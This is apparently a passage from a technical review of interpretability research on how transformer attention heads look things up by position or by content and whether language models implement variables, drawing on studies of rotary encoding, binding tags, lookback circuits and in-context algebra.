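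Models can also reduce the content effect by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the effect on a scale from 0, where plausibility makes no difference to a model's judgements, to 1, where it determines all of them. Written reasoning lowered the effect from 0.35 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.21 to 0.01 in Qwen3-14B. Yet across the ten models, the directions for validity and truth remained about as similar as before, so a model's internal representations can still mix validity with truth even when content barely affects its answers.

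## When do trained models look up by content and when by position?

Heads that match identical tokens, rhymes or names depend on what the earlier positions contain, while a previous-token head attends one position back regardless of what is there. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, propose distinguishing these heads by rearranging the vectors at the earlier positions and checking whether the head's scores stay with the positions or move with the vectors.

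### Moving the vectors

Take a head that scores three earlier positions, which hold the vectors for A, B and C. Besides the three actual scores, one can compute the score that each vector would get at each of the other positions. The table does this for two imaginary heads:

| Vector | First head, at positions 1, 2, 3 | Second head, at positions 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 5 |
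| C | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the text A B C, both heads attend to B. If A and B change places, the first head still attends to position 2, which now holds A, while the second follows B to position 1. Urrutia and colleagues call the first head positional and the second symbolic. If L(v, j) is the score that vector v gets at position j, and xⱼ is the vector actually there, then for all earlier positions j and k

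positional: L(xₖ, j) = L(xⱼ, j)

symbolic: L(xⱼ, k) = L(xⱼ, j)

Both definitions describe a head on one particular text, so the same head can be positional on one text and symbolic on another.

A head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives all the earlier positions the same score. If A is at position 1 and C is at position 3, replacing A with C at position 1 changes the vector but not the position, so a positional head gives the same score. Moving C from position 1 to position 3 then changes the position but not the vector, so a symbolic head also gives the same score. A head that is both must therefore give A at position 1 the same score as C at position 3, and the argument works for any two positions.

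Urrutia and colleagues also prove a version for heads that are only nearly positional and nearly symbolic. Let P be the average squared change in score when the vector changes, and S the average when the position changes. Then

variance of the scores ≤ P + S

The variance of the scores is half the average squared difference between two scores picked at random. Each difference is the sum of a vector change and a position change, and the square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so the variance is at most P + S. If P and S are both 0.01, the standard deviation is at most about 0.14, and a position whose score is one standard deviation above average gets at most about 15 percent more attention than a position with an average score.

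Here "symbolic" means only that the score depends on the vector and not on its position, which is less than the word suggests. The vector may represent a token, a rhyme, a meaning or a record of the previous token, and the head that links "in" with "keep" could count as symbolic too. The test moves vectors around but never replaces one with another, so it can't distinguish steps 2, 3 and 4 of the scale. It can definitely place only a positional head's attention, which belongs at step 1.

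A vector can also contain information about position. Suppose an early layer writes "third line" into the vectors of the third line of a text, and a later head matches on that label. If we move the vectors themselves, the label moves with them, and the head looks symbolic. If we reorder the lines and run the model again, the early layer labels whichever line is now third, and the same head looks positional.

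### Early layers, late layers and rotation speeds

To measure real heads, Urrutia and colleagues gave language models a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, with lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", and then asked for one person's colour. They computed a head's average attention to each line before and after swapping two lines. Suppose the head's attention to the earlier and later positions has a ratio of 9 to 1 before the swap. If the ratio is still 9 to 1 afterwards, the positional score for that swap is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.22. If it becomes 1 to 9, the scores are reversed. Both scores are cosine similarities, and swaps count for more when the two lines receive very different amounts of attention. A head that attends to both lines equally scores 1 on both measures, as the theorem would suggest.

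In a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers symbolic. This order fits the induction circuit, in which a positional previous-token head comes before an induction head that matches on content, although the scores alone don't show that these heads form such circuits. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question concerned the first line, and the balance gradually shifted as the relevant line moved towards the end of the list. The scores therefore describe how heads behave on a given prompt rather than fixed types of head.

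The two kinds of behaviour also use different parts of the rotary encoding. This encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair at its own speed. In Gemma 2, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position, or a full circle in about six positions. The slowest turns by about 6 degrees over 1,000 positions, so distance hardly affects how well the query and key match on that pair. A head's attention score is the sum of the contributions from all its pairs, so the researchers could measure each pair's behaviour separately. The slow pairs behaved symbolically, and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. Some of the fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means they spread attention almost evenly.

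To check that rotation speed affects what a head can do, the researchers trained one-layer models with a single head and a single speed on two tasks. In the index task, the input is a list of symbols followed by a number j, and the answer is the jth symbol. A symbolic head can't do this, because shuffling the list leaves its output unchanged but changes the right answer. A positional head can, if every earlier position has the same key and the query for j is rotated so that position i gets the score

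cos(θ(j − i))

where θ is the angle per position. The score is highest at i = j, provided the rotation is slow enough that no other position comes round to the same angle. In the retrieval task, each item joins a symbol to a number, and the model has to find the item with a given symbol, wherever it is. A positional head can't do this in a simple model without a feed-forward block, while a head with no information about position can.

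As the analysis predicts, the trained models learned the index task only with fairly fast rotation and the retrieval task only with slow rotation. When the rotation was too slow for the index task, most errors were on symbols in the middle of the list. The researchers note that this resembles "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to overlook information halfway through a long text.

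### Following numbers and following letters

Both kinds of lookup can be chained, as indirection requires. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained transformers on two versions of such a chain. In the number task, each number states how many positions to go back. In

c k 2 1

one starts at the final 1 and goes back one position to the 2, then back two positions to the answer, c. In the letter task, each item is a pair, and its second letter is the first letter of the next item to visit. In

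K5 C2 DC GD

the final D leads to DC, whose C leads to the answer, C2. The number task follows relative addresses, while the letter task follows names, like a program in which w stands for j and j for k.

The researchers used 12 layers with one head each and chains of up to four steps. Accuracy peaked only after the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads. The number task needed positional heads to count back, and training produced symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers. Positional heads could also have carried it, because this only requires a head to attend to its own position.

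The positional heads unexpectedly resolve a chain from its far end. At a position containing a number, a head attends to the position the number points to, but copies what is there only if it is a letter. In the example above, one layer replaces the 2 with c, and a later layer copies that c to the position of the final 1. A chain of four steps therefore needs four such operations. The model learned one-step chains first and longer ones later, as more positional heads formed. In the letter task, it learned chains of all lengths at almost the same time, because they all depended on a symbolic head in the last layer.

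The tasks differed most on longer inputs. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the inputs by adding irrelevant symbols at the start, which left the chain unchanged. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90 percent up to a length of 850, 53 times the training length. On the number task, the model barely worked beyond the lengths it was trained on.

Their explanation concerns the gap between the best score and the second best. A head that attends by rotation places all positions around a circle, so they lie closer together as their number grows. For n positions, the gap in their construction is at most 2π²/n², or about 0.002 when n is 100. A symbolic head instead places the letters around the circle, and a longer text doesn't add letters. With eight letters and no rotation, the bound is about 0.29 at any length. With the slow rotation typical of one layer in the trained model, it is still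 0.13 at length 100. In both kinds of head, as in the induction head, the softmax also spreads attention over more positions as the text gets longer.

Larger models show the same difference. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 a one-step version of each task and did not let them reason before answering. With 32 symbols, every model was right less than half the time on the number task and more than 88 percent of the time on the letter task. With 100 symbols, accuracy fell below 10 percent for numbers and stayed above 65 percent for letters. These tests measure only the answers, so the models may have failed at counting for reasons other than crowded positions.

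Lookup by location can still work on long inputs. Faria and Candido Junior's machines, which use location-based addressing, worked well beyond their training length in the best runs. Their built-in shift moves exactly one row regardless of memory length, while a rotary head must pick out a position by small differences in angle.

### Content that changes the distance

Rotary encoding has another drawback when a task needs both content and position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, describe each pair of numbers in a query or key as an arrow with a length and a direction. If the query's arrow has length a, the key's has length b, and their directions differ by φ before rotation, then at a distance of d positions the pair adds

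a b cos(dθ − φ)

to the score. Lengths and directions both depend on the tokens. With θ = 0.1, a key for which φ is 0.3 matches best three positions back, while one for which φ is 0.5 matches best five positions back. What a token is therefore affects where the head looks.

The proposed alternative, PoPE, uses only the lengths of the arrows for content. It replaces φ with a learned angle shared by all tokens, so content can raise or lower a peak in the score but can't move it to another distance.

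The researchers compared the encodings on a task they call indirect indexing. The model reads a string of letters, one letter from it and an offset, and has to return the letter at that offset. Given

QEOHoUbKfeSrMVNlCzXu, z, −3

the answer is N, three places to the left of z. This requires content to find the starting point and position to move from there, a combination that the Neural Turing Machine also learned to use. Transformers with rotary encoding averaged 11 percent accuracy over three training runs, while those with PoPE averaged 95 percent.

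On ordinary text, the benefit was much smaller. At 774 million parameters, PoPE lowered perplexity from 15.85 to 15.45. Without further training, a PoPE model trained on texts of 1,024 tokens also performed much better than a standard rotary model on texts ten times as long.

Separating content from position may not account for all of PoPE's advantage over rotary encoding. PoPE also rotates every number separately, which doubles the number of rotation speeds in each head, and it computes the lengths with a smooth function that is always positive. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried replacing that function with a simpler one that sets negative numbers to zero. The lengths still couldn't change the best distance, but the model predicted ordinary text no better than one with rotary encoding. They don't report the simpler version's result on indirect indexing, where the separation should matter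 most.

### Dividing one score into two parts

Some models rotate only part of each query and key, so one can calculate how much the rotated and unrotated parts each contribute to a head's score. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, did this for a head in Pythia-1B that helps to close brackets. The model rotates 64 of the 256 numbers in each of the head's keys. The head tends to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open. After "( [ ]", for example, that is the round bracket, so the model should write ")".

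| Numbers used for the score | How often attention peaks at the right bracket |
|---|---|
| All | 17.57% |
| Unrotated only | 15.27% |
| Rotated only | 0.041% |

The head finds the right bracket almost as often without the rotated numbers, but almost never with only those numbers. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the key at the right bracket with the key of a different type of bracket at the same position in another text. The head's average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063, although the position had not changed.

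This is good evidence that the head relies on what its keys contain, but not that it relies only on which bracket is there. To know which bracket is still open, the model has to track the nesting, and Ji and colleagues found that earlier components write this information into the residual stream. When they removed it, the share of closing brackets that the model predicted correctly fell from 61 to 15 percent. The unrotated numbers could therefore include structural information, such as how deeply a bracket is nested. The head's attention also peaks at the right bracket in fewer than one case in five.

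DeepSeek's models divide the attention score by design. Their multi-head latent attention, introduced to save memory, compresses the residual stream at each position into a short vector. All heads compute their values and the unrotated part of their keys from this vector. The rotated part comes directly from the residual stream. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model of this type and tested what linear classifiers could recover from the compressed vectors.

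In layer 12, the classifiers identified whether a token referred to a character in a story with 95.5 percent accuracy, using either the compressed vector or the full stream. They identified which sixteenth of the text a token was in with 21.7 percent accuracy from the compressed vector and 37.2 percent from the full stream. Guessing would give 6.25 percent, so the compressed vectors retain some information about position, although S and colleagues call them a pure representation of content. The other path can also carry content, because the model computes the rotated part of each key from the token's own stream before rotating it. The study didn't measure how much each part contributes to any head's attention, and it covers only one training run of one model.

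One can apply a similar division to any rotary head, even if the model rotates every number. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the score into the part it would have without rotation and the change that rotation makes. If M(d) is the head's query-key matrix at distance d, then

score = xᵢᵀ M(0) xⱼ + xᵢᵀ (M(d) − M(0)) xⱼ

Bento compares the sizes of the two matrices, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The result is zero if distance can't affect the head's scores on any text, and computing it requires only the weights. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores tended to have lower values (rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74). The ten strongest induction heads in each model were all in the lowest 30 percent.

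This supports the idealised account, in which the matching step compares a token with a record regardless of distance. However, the measure captures only a head's capacity to use position, and a head with a low value isn't necessarily an induction head. The measure also doesn't show how a head selects among several matches, which may need only slight sensitivity to distance.

### Three ways to find what Ann loves

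None of these measurements shows which kind of lookup determines a model's answer. For this, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied texts that pair people with things they love. They distinguish three ways in which a model could find the answer to "What does Ann love?":

- The positional mechanism works out which group Ann belongs to, such as the second, and retrieves the item from that group.
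- The lexical mechanism retrieves the item from the group that contains the name Ann.
- The reflexive mechanism first obtains a pointer to the answer itself, say "pie", and then uses the pointer to find that word in the text.

In an ordinary run, all three lead to the same answer, so the researchers combined two runs. The model read the first text below, and just before it retrieved the answer, they replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from a run on the second text.

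| | Groups | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second text | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

The replaced stream carries information from the second question into the first text. If that information means "second group", the model answers "jam". If it means "Ann", the model answers "ale", because Ann loves ale in the first text. If it is a pointer to "pie", the model answers "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the replacement had no effect.

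The last mechanism needed a further test because "pie" is also the answer to the second question, so the researchers might have transferred a finished answer. They therefore changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a word that doesn't occur in the first text. The model answered "cod" only when they made the replacement one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer. The earlier signal was therefore a pointer, which is useless if the text doesn't contain the word it points to.

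Pointers are useful because the causal mask prevents a position from storing information about later words. In "Tim loves tea", the position at "Tim" can't contain a record of "tea", so a model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name marked with "tea". It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea", retrieve the pointer from there and follow it back to "Tim". As expected, models relied on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group and on the lexical mechanism when it came last.

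Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten. Earlier studies had mostly used texts with two or three groups, where the positional mechanism explained the answers well. With 20 groups, it still dominated at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated. The signal seems to become vague in the middle, indicating something like "around the tenth group", while the other two mechanisms point to single groups.

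The researchers then built a simple formula to predict the model's choice. It gives group i the score

bell curve around the positional group + bonus if i is the lexical group + bonus if i is the reflexive group

The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. The researchers fitted its width and the bonuses to data from 8,000 combinations of the three signals. For one Gemma model on one task, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's summary calls this "95 percent agreement", but it isn't the share of answers the formula predicted correctly. Using the positional group alone gave a similarity of 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with a single exact position lowered the similarity to about 0.85. When the answer came last in its group, omitting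 the lexical bonus lowered the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75.

With enough filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became even vaguer. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the groups, except the very first. The researchers suggest that this may explain why models lose track of information in the middle of long texts.

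### Does lookup by position do the work of variables?

The positional mechanism is the best candidate so far for a content-independent lookup in a language model. In the combined run, the signal for "second group" retrieved jam, even though jam was in the third group of the text that the signal came from. The retrieval didn't depend on the name in the group or the value bound to it, just as reading cell 14 doesn't depend on what the cell contains.

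But this is only the second half of the lookup. The model must first match the name in the question with a name in the text to find out that Ann is in the second group. The possible second route to induction in GPT-2 has the same structure. The model also has to write the group number into the residual stream as it reads, and later heads have to match on it, so the location is stored as content. How models form such labels is a question about binding tags and the circuits that look back for them.

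In the number task, the text states how far to go back, so there is no name to match. Here a trained model does use content-free lookup and even chains it. But the model has no link from a name to an address, so it follows pointers but has no variables. Indirect indexing requires this link, because the model has to find z before it can count from there, and ordinary rotary transformers mostly failed at this task.

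A variable can be looked up by matching on its name, without content-free lookup. The lexical mechanism does this without using the bound value. The reflexive mechanism is less like dereferencing a variable, because its last step finds the answer by a pointer specific to that answer, so the match depends on the bound value. An earlier step has already retrieved the pointer, so the mechanism avoids the Neural Turing Machine's problem of needing to know a value in order to find it. If two people loved the same thing, a pointer that matched both copies of the word would still give the right answer.

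Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test that case, because every person and item in their lists was different. The people in the lists also never changed their minds about what they loved, so the experiments provide little evidence about reassignment. Urrutia and colleagues (2025) do address reassignment, using a version of the retrieval task in which a symbol occurs several times with different numbers and only the last one counts. They prove that a simple one-head model that solves this task can be neither purely positional nor purely symbolic, so its head must use both a variable's name and its position to return the current value. One head is enough if it has two rotation speeds, one of them zero. The part that doesn't rotate finds the matching symbols, and the part that rotates slowly favours the latest. In their experiments, models could learn the task only if they had both speeds and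 the nonzero speed wasn't too high.

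## Do other attention circuits come closer to variables?

The induction circuit has no names apart from the words themselves. It compares one x with another x, so it can't distinguish x as a variable from x as a value. It also finds old values as readily as the current one. In other circuits, attention heads compare something else, such as a variable's name stored beside a number, a place in a pattern, or a tag the model attaches to a word as it processes the text. We can judge each circuit by what it matches, what it returns and which of the six requirements for variables it meets.

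### Learning to run programs

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on programs such as

`b = 8; q = b; z = q; #z:`

where the last part asks for the value of z. Each real program has 16 assignments followed by a question. The variables are single letters, the numbers are single digits, and the answer is up to four assignments away from the question. The remaining lines are distractors, some of which branch off from the right chain. The model has 12 layers, with eight heads in each, and 37.8 million parameters.

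The model's accuracy rose in three phases. At first it was about 12 percent, because the model had learned only that the answer is a digit. It then jumped to 56 percent, when the model mostly gave the number on the first or second line. This is often correct because long chains tend to begin near the top of the program. Finally, accuracy rose above 99.9 percent. Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

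To see how the trained model gets from z to 8, the researchers changed the 8 to another digit, ran the program again, and copied the residual stream from one position and layer of this second run into the first. If the answer changed to the new digit, that part of the stream was carrying the number. In the program above, the number travels from the 8 to the b in `q = b`, then to the q in `z = q`, then to the z in the question, and finally to the colon, where the model answers. The model thus resolves the chain starting from the number, as transformers do when they follow a chain of relative positions. One head in layer 8 helps with both the second and third steps, which suggests a shared procedure rather than a separate one for each step.

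Following the number shows where it goes, but not how the heads find it. The position of the 8 in `b = 8` provides better evidence, since the stream there contains both the number and the name of the variable on the left. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions of the stream that represent numbers and 26 that represent names. The answer changed as expected 92 percent of the time when they replaced only the number directions with those from another program, and 87 percent of the time when they replaced the name directions.

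The stored name resembles the induction circuit's record of the previous token, except that it skips the equals sign. A later b can therefore match the stored name and retrieve the bound value, 8. The model also handles variables that share a value, such as b, q and z here, which are all 8. It did just as well when the researchers left 10 percent of the variable-number pairings out of training, although the training data still included every letter and digit. They report no test of reassignment.

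Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses its residual stream as an addressable memory. Their results fit a memory that the model searches by name, and they don't require numbered locations. The researchers also tried to read the values of all variables from the stream at the end of each line, but their classifiers got at most 31 percent of the assigned variables right. This doesn't count against a memory spread over many positions, since a computer's memory is also spread over many cells.

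### The shortcut that survived

The model kept its shortcut of answering with the number on the first line. In most programs where that number is the right answer, the first layer copies it directly to the final colon, bypassing the chain. When the answer is elsewhere, the name-matching mechanism overrides the shortcut. The shortcut is the only known lookup in this model that goes by location, and it has nothing to do with variables because it fetches whatever is on line 1.

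The two methods differ in how well they work on programs of other lengths. In tests on programs of 2 to 25 lines, the model stayed accurate when the answer was on the second line or later. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The near-perfect score on ordinary test programs therefore includes many answers that the model reached without dereferencing anything.

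The model also handled chains of up to 13 assignments, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. It can't have done this by copying the number across one assignment per layer, because the number would have to move 14 times to reach the colon and the model has only 12 layers. It must combine steps or use some other cue. If these programs also had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three lines for distractors, so there would be few wrong numbers to choose from. Even in chains of four assignments, the patching signal faded or vanished after the second.

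### Patterns filled with new words

Marcus's infants learned that the third syllable repeats the first, something the induction circuit can't do. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* examined how Llama3-70B, an ordinary language model, handles such patterns. The model read two complete examples of the pattern ABA or ABB, made of randomly chosen English tokens, and then the first two tokens of a third example. It completed the third example correctly 95 percent of the time, even though the examples shared no tokens.

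The researchers propose that three types of head do this in turn:

| Heads | What they match | What they return |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads (early layers) | Identical tokens within an example | The place of the earlier token, such as "first" |
| Symbolic induction heads (middle layers) | The stage reached in the pattern | The label of the item that comes next |
| Retrieval heads (late layers) | That label | The token with that label in the unfinished example |

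Only the retrieval heads look up a bound value, and they do it by matching a label instead of a token.

The main test used pairs of texts with the same answer. With one complete example instead of two, such a pair might be:

| | Complete example | Unfinished example | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | sun jar sun | fox pen | ABA | fox |
| Second text | jar sun sun | pen fox | ABB | fox |

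The complete example ends in "sun" in both texts, but it repeats the first item in the first text (ABA) and the second item in the second text (ABB). The researchers inserted the outputs of heads from the second text into a run on the first. If a head's output represents only the word "sun", this should change nothing. If it represents the word's role in the pattern, the model should switch to ABB and answer "pen", which is wrong for both original texts. Some early heads pushed the model towards "pen" when their outputs were inserted at the end of the complete examples, and some middle heads did so at the end of the text.

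These heads are also necessary. Disabling the most influential heads of any one type soon reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until nearly all were gone. The symbolic induction heads also differ from ordinary induction heads, since the scores for the two kinds of induction had a correlation of only 0.13 across the model's heads.

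The labels are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two types were more alike when the token was the same, even if its role differed. The researchers suggest that this may explain some of the ways content affects reasoning in language models.

A "variable" in this circuit may also be just a position. A is always the first item of an example and B the second, so "the value of A" and "the first item" refer to the same token. The researchers propose that the label consists of relative position. This label still doesn't depend on the tokens, but a variable in a program doesn't have to appear in a fixed position. Adding a varying number of filler words to each example would distinguish the two interpretations.

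The symbolic induction heads were also largely the same heads that produce "function vectors", which represent a task the model has picked up from examples, such as giving antonyms. Heads' scores for the two roles had a correlation of 0.82. These heads may therefore pass on an instruction, "repeat the first item", instead of a symbol for A. With only two patterns, an instruction and a symbol would have the same effects.

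The circuit does handle a kind of reassignment. A stands for a new word in every example, and the retrieval heads attend to the word in the unfinished example, not the words in earlier examples.

### Tags that tie words together

Language models also have to keep track of who goes with what in ordinary sentences. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model gives each person and country a tag, called a binding ID, and that it answers by finding the country whose tag goes with Bob's. They represent a tag as a vector added to the word's own vector:

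stream at "France" = vector for France + first country tag

stream at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + second country tag

The people have tags of the same kind. By averaging over many texts, the researchers estimated the difference between the second tag and the first. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should exchange the countries' tags but leave the countries themselves unchanged. The model should then answer as if Alice lived in Thailand. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, the accuracy of the answers, judged by the original text, was as follows:

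| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original pairs, so the answers are right again. Using random vectors in place of the difference had almost no effect.

The tags don't depend on which people and countries a text mentions, since the averages came from texts with many different ones. They also don't depend on the vectors' positions. When the researchers changed the rotary encoding so that the vectors for Alice and Bob appeared to be in each other's positions, the answers hardly changed. The tags may still come from the order in which the model read the names, since a tag already written into a vector stays there when the vector's apparent position changes. Feng and Steinhardt studied how the stream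 stores these tags, not how the model assigns them.

This arrangement resembles Gallistel's indirect addressing more closely than induction does. The name "Bob" leads to a tag, which leads to the country. Changing the country doesn't affect the tag, so the lookup doesn't depend on the bound value. But the tags vary continuously, and the model has more trouble distinguishing tags that lie close together, whereas a computer distinguishes neighbouring addresses as easily as distant ones.

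Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. Tags taken from one task also worked in others. But they also found a question-answering task that models solve differently, using a method they call direct binding.

### Looking back twice

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that uses tags in two successive lookups. They used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

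In their account, the model tags every character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the tags of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", which also has the tag "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model also copies their tags to the end of the text. A first lookup matches these copies with those at "coffee" and returns "second drink". A second lookup matches this tag and returns the word "coffee".

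Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places, and a later match between the copies retrieves whatever is stored beside one of them. In induction, the model makes only one copy, the record of A at the position of B. The second A is another occurrence of the same token. In the first of the two lookbacks, the matched items and the returned item are all tags, so the match doesn't have to involve a drink.

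To test the second lookup, the researchers used another story in which Carla came first and had tea. They copied the residual stream at the final colon from this story into the run on the original one. In Llama-3-70B, the result depended on the layer:

| Layers copied | Answer | What the stream apparently held |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | "first drink" |
| After 56 | tea | the word "tea" |

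If the model takes "first drink" from the second story and looks this up in the first, it should say "beer", which is the answer to neither question. The researchers saw the predicted change consistently across 80 pairs of stories.

To test the first lookup, they reversed the order of the two sentences, then replaced the stream at each drink with the stream at the same drink in the reversed story. This kept the word the same but changed its tags. In layers 33 to 38, the replacement made the model answer with the other drink.

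When a story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, a further lookback seems to retrieve information about Carla to update what Bob believes. The researchers could not determine exactly what it retrieves, because stories with only two characters leave too few alternatives. They found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

Using only two characters also limits the main result. A model could pass the tests with any signal that distinguishes "first" from "second", so they can't show whether it could supply a distinct tag for each of 20 drinks. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of that length, the positional signal became vague in the middle, and the models also relied on lexical and reflexive lookups. So tags based on order are only part of how language models retrieve such pairs.

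### Letters that change their meaning

The associations of familiar words can make it hard to tell whether a model is following a rule. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removes them by giving letters new meanings in every text. The letters stand for elements of groups. A group is a set with a way of combining any two elements into a third, like the hours on a clock, where 9 and 5 combine to make 2. Each text is a list of facts such as "kb = i", and the model has to complete the next one. The same 16 letters are reassigned at random for each text, so k might be the equivalent of 3 o'clock in one text and of midnight in another.

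This amounts to training on the renaming test, because every renaming of a text is as likely as the text itself. A four-layer transformer became almost perfect, even on facts it couldn't copy from earlier in the text. It was also almost perfect on eight-element groups that it had never seen in training. But the vocabulary was always the same 16 letters, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could handle new ones.

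The model often answers by copying. If "kc = f" has appeared before, one head in the last layer attends from the new "kc =" to that f and raises f's score. When Todd and colleagues inserted this head's output into a text with nothing to copy, the probability of the copied letter rose by 0.91 on average. No other head raised it by more than 0.08. If only "ck = f" has appeared, the same head copies that f, which is right in groups where the order of the two elements doesn't matter.

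The head resembles an induction head that matches two letters instead of one, and it has the same trouble with reassignment. When the researchers added a false fact, so that a text contained both "kc = f" and "kc = j", the head attended to both answers and raised their scores.

When copying is impossible, the model can use other procedures that work for any letters. Every group has an identity element, which leaves the other elements unchanged, as adding 12 hours does on a clock. If "dc = c" has appeared, d must be the identity, so "dp =" should be followed by p. One head raises the scores of both d and p, and the copying head lowers the score of d. Neither head needs a permanent link between the letter d and the identity.

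The model can also eliminate answers. Suppose a text contains these facts:

pf = p, pp = e, pn = f, ee = n, ae = f

The letters p, e, f, a and n belong to the same group. In a group, combining p with different elements gives different results, so "pe" can't equal p, e or f, which are already the results of combining p with other elements. It can't equal n either, because combining another element with e already gives n, so the answer must be a. Todd and colleagues found one subspace of the attention output that represents which letters belong to the group, and another that represents which answers are already ruled out. Replacing the contents of either one changed the answer as predicted. However, they found these subspaces by training them to produce the predicted answers, which is weaker evidence than finding the same subspaces without that guidance.

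The model did much worse when it had to combine facts in sequence, getting only about 60 percent of answers right. To work out xy from "gd = y", "xg = f" and "fd = z", one replaces y with gd, combines x with g to get f, and then combines f with d to get z. The result of one lookup becomes part of the next cue, as in indirection.

These letters are variables in the sense that their meanings are not fixed in advance, but unlike a program, the model never binds a letter to a separate value. In "kc = f", the pair kc acts as a name and f as its value, while in "fc = k", f is part of the name. The experiment is better evidence for rules that pass the renaming test than for storing and retrieving bound values.

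### A production system built from attention

None of these trained models meets all six requirements, but attention can meet them. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) proved this by construction in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. They designed a language for writing production systems, the class of if-then programs that includes Soar, and a compiler that turns these programs into the weights of a modified transformer.

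They divide the residual stream at each position into registers, one for each variable. One register might hold the current symbol and another its role in the text. A rule's condition becomes a match between query and key, and its action becomes a value vector that writes new contents into registers. For example, a rule can make a position take over the role stored at an earlier position if both positions hold the same symbol.

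Writing a new value to a register replaces the old one. Suppose a register uses (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and currently holds A. To write B, the network adds twice the vector for B, which gives (1, 2). It then sets the largest number to 1 and the rest to 0, leaving (0, 1). An ordinary transformer has no built-in step of this kind.

One of their programs completes patterns from a single example. Given

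B C V D E → D E V B C

F G V J K L →

it should write J K L V F G, with the phrases on either side of V exchanged. To continue a phrase, for example from J to K, the network matches the current symbol and copies the one after it, just like an induction head. To start a new phrase, it matches roles instead. After writing V, it finds in the example's answer that the first phrase comes next. It then looks for the first phrase of the new line and copies F. No match between symbols could lead from B to F.

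The compiled network got all 1,000 examples right in each of four tests, including tests with new symbols, longer phrases and more phrases. Smolensky and colleagues also trained three ordinary transformers on the task. These were right 86 to almost 100 percent of the time with familiar symbols, but less than 1 percent of the time with symbols that had appeared only in simple copying exercises.

The researchers also proved that their language can express any computation a Turing machine can perform, so a system that finds everything by matching can compute whatever a classical computer can. The proof doesn't show that a network would learn to do this, and the network it describes differs from a language model in several ways. Each head attends to exactly one position, each register holds exactly one value, and groups of layers can repeat as often as necessary. One of the rules for analysing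 the example also uses information from later positions, which a language model's mask blocks.

### Is a tag a name?

All these circuits keep storage separate from use, and all apply a common procedure to the values they were tested on, though the labels in the ABA circuit still carry traces of the tokens. They differ on the other four requirements:

| Circuit | Name distinct from value | Reassignment | Indirection | Two variables with the same value |
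|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program model | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| ABA and ABB patterns | Yes, if a place counts as a name | Yes, with each new example | From label to word | Not shown |
| Binding tags | Yes | Not shown | From name to tag to value | Not shown |
| Lookbacks | Yes | Not shown | Yes, in two lookups | Not shown |
| Algebra model | No, any letter can be either | No, both answers compete | Weak | Yes |
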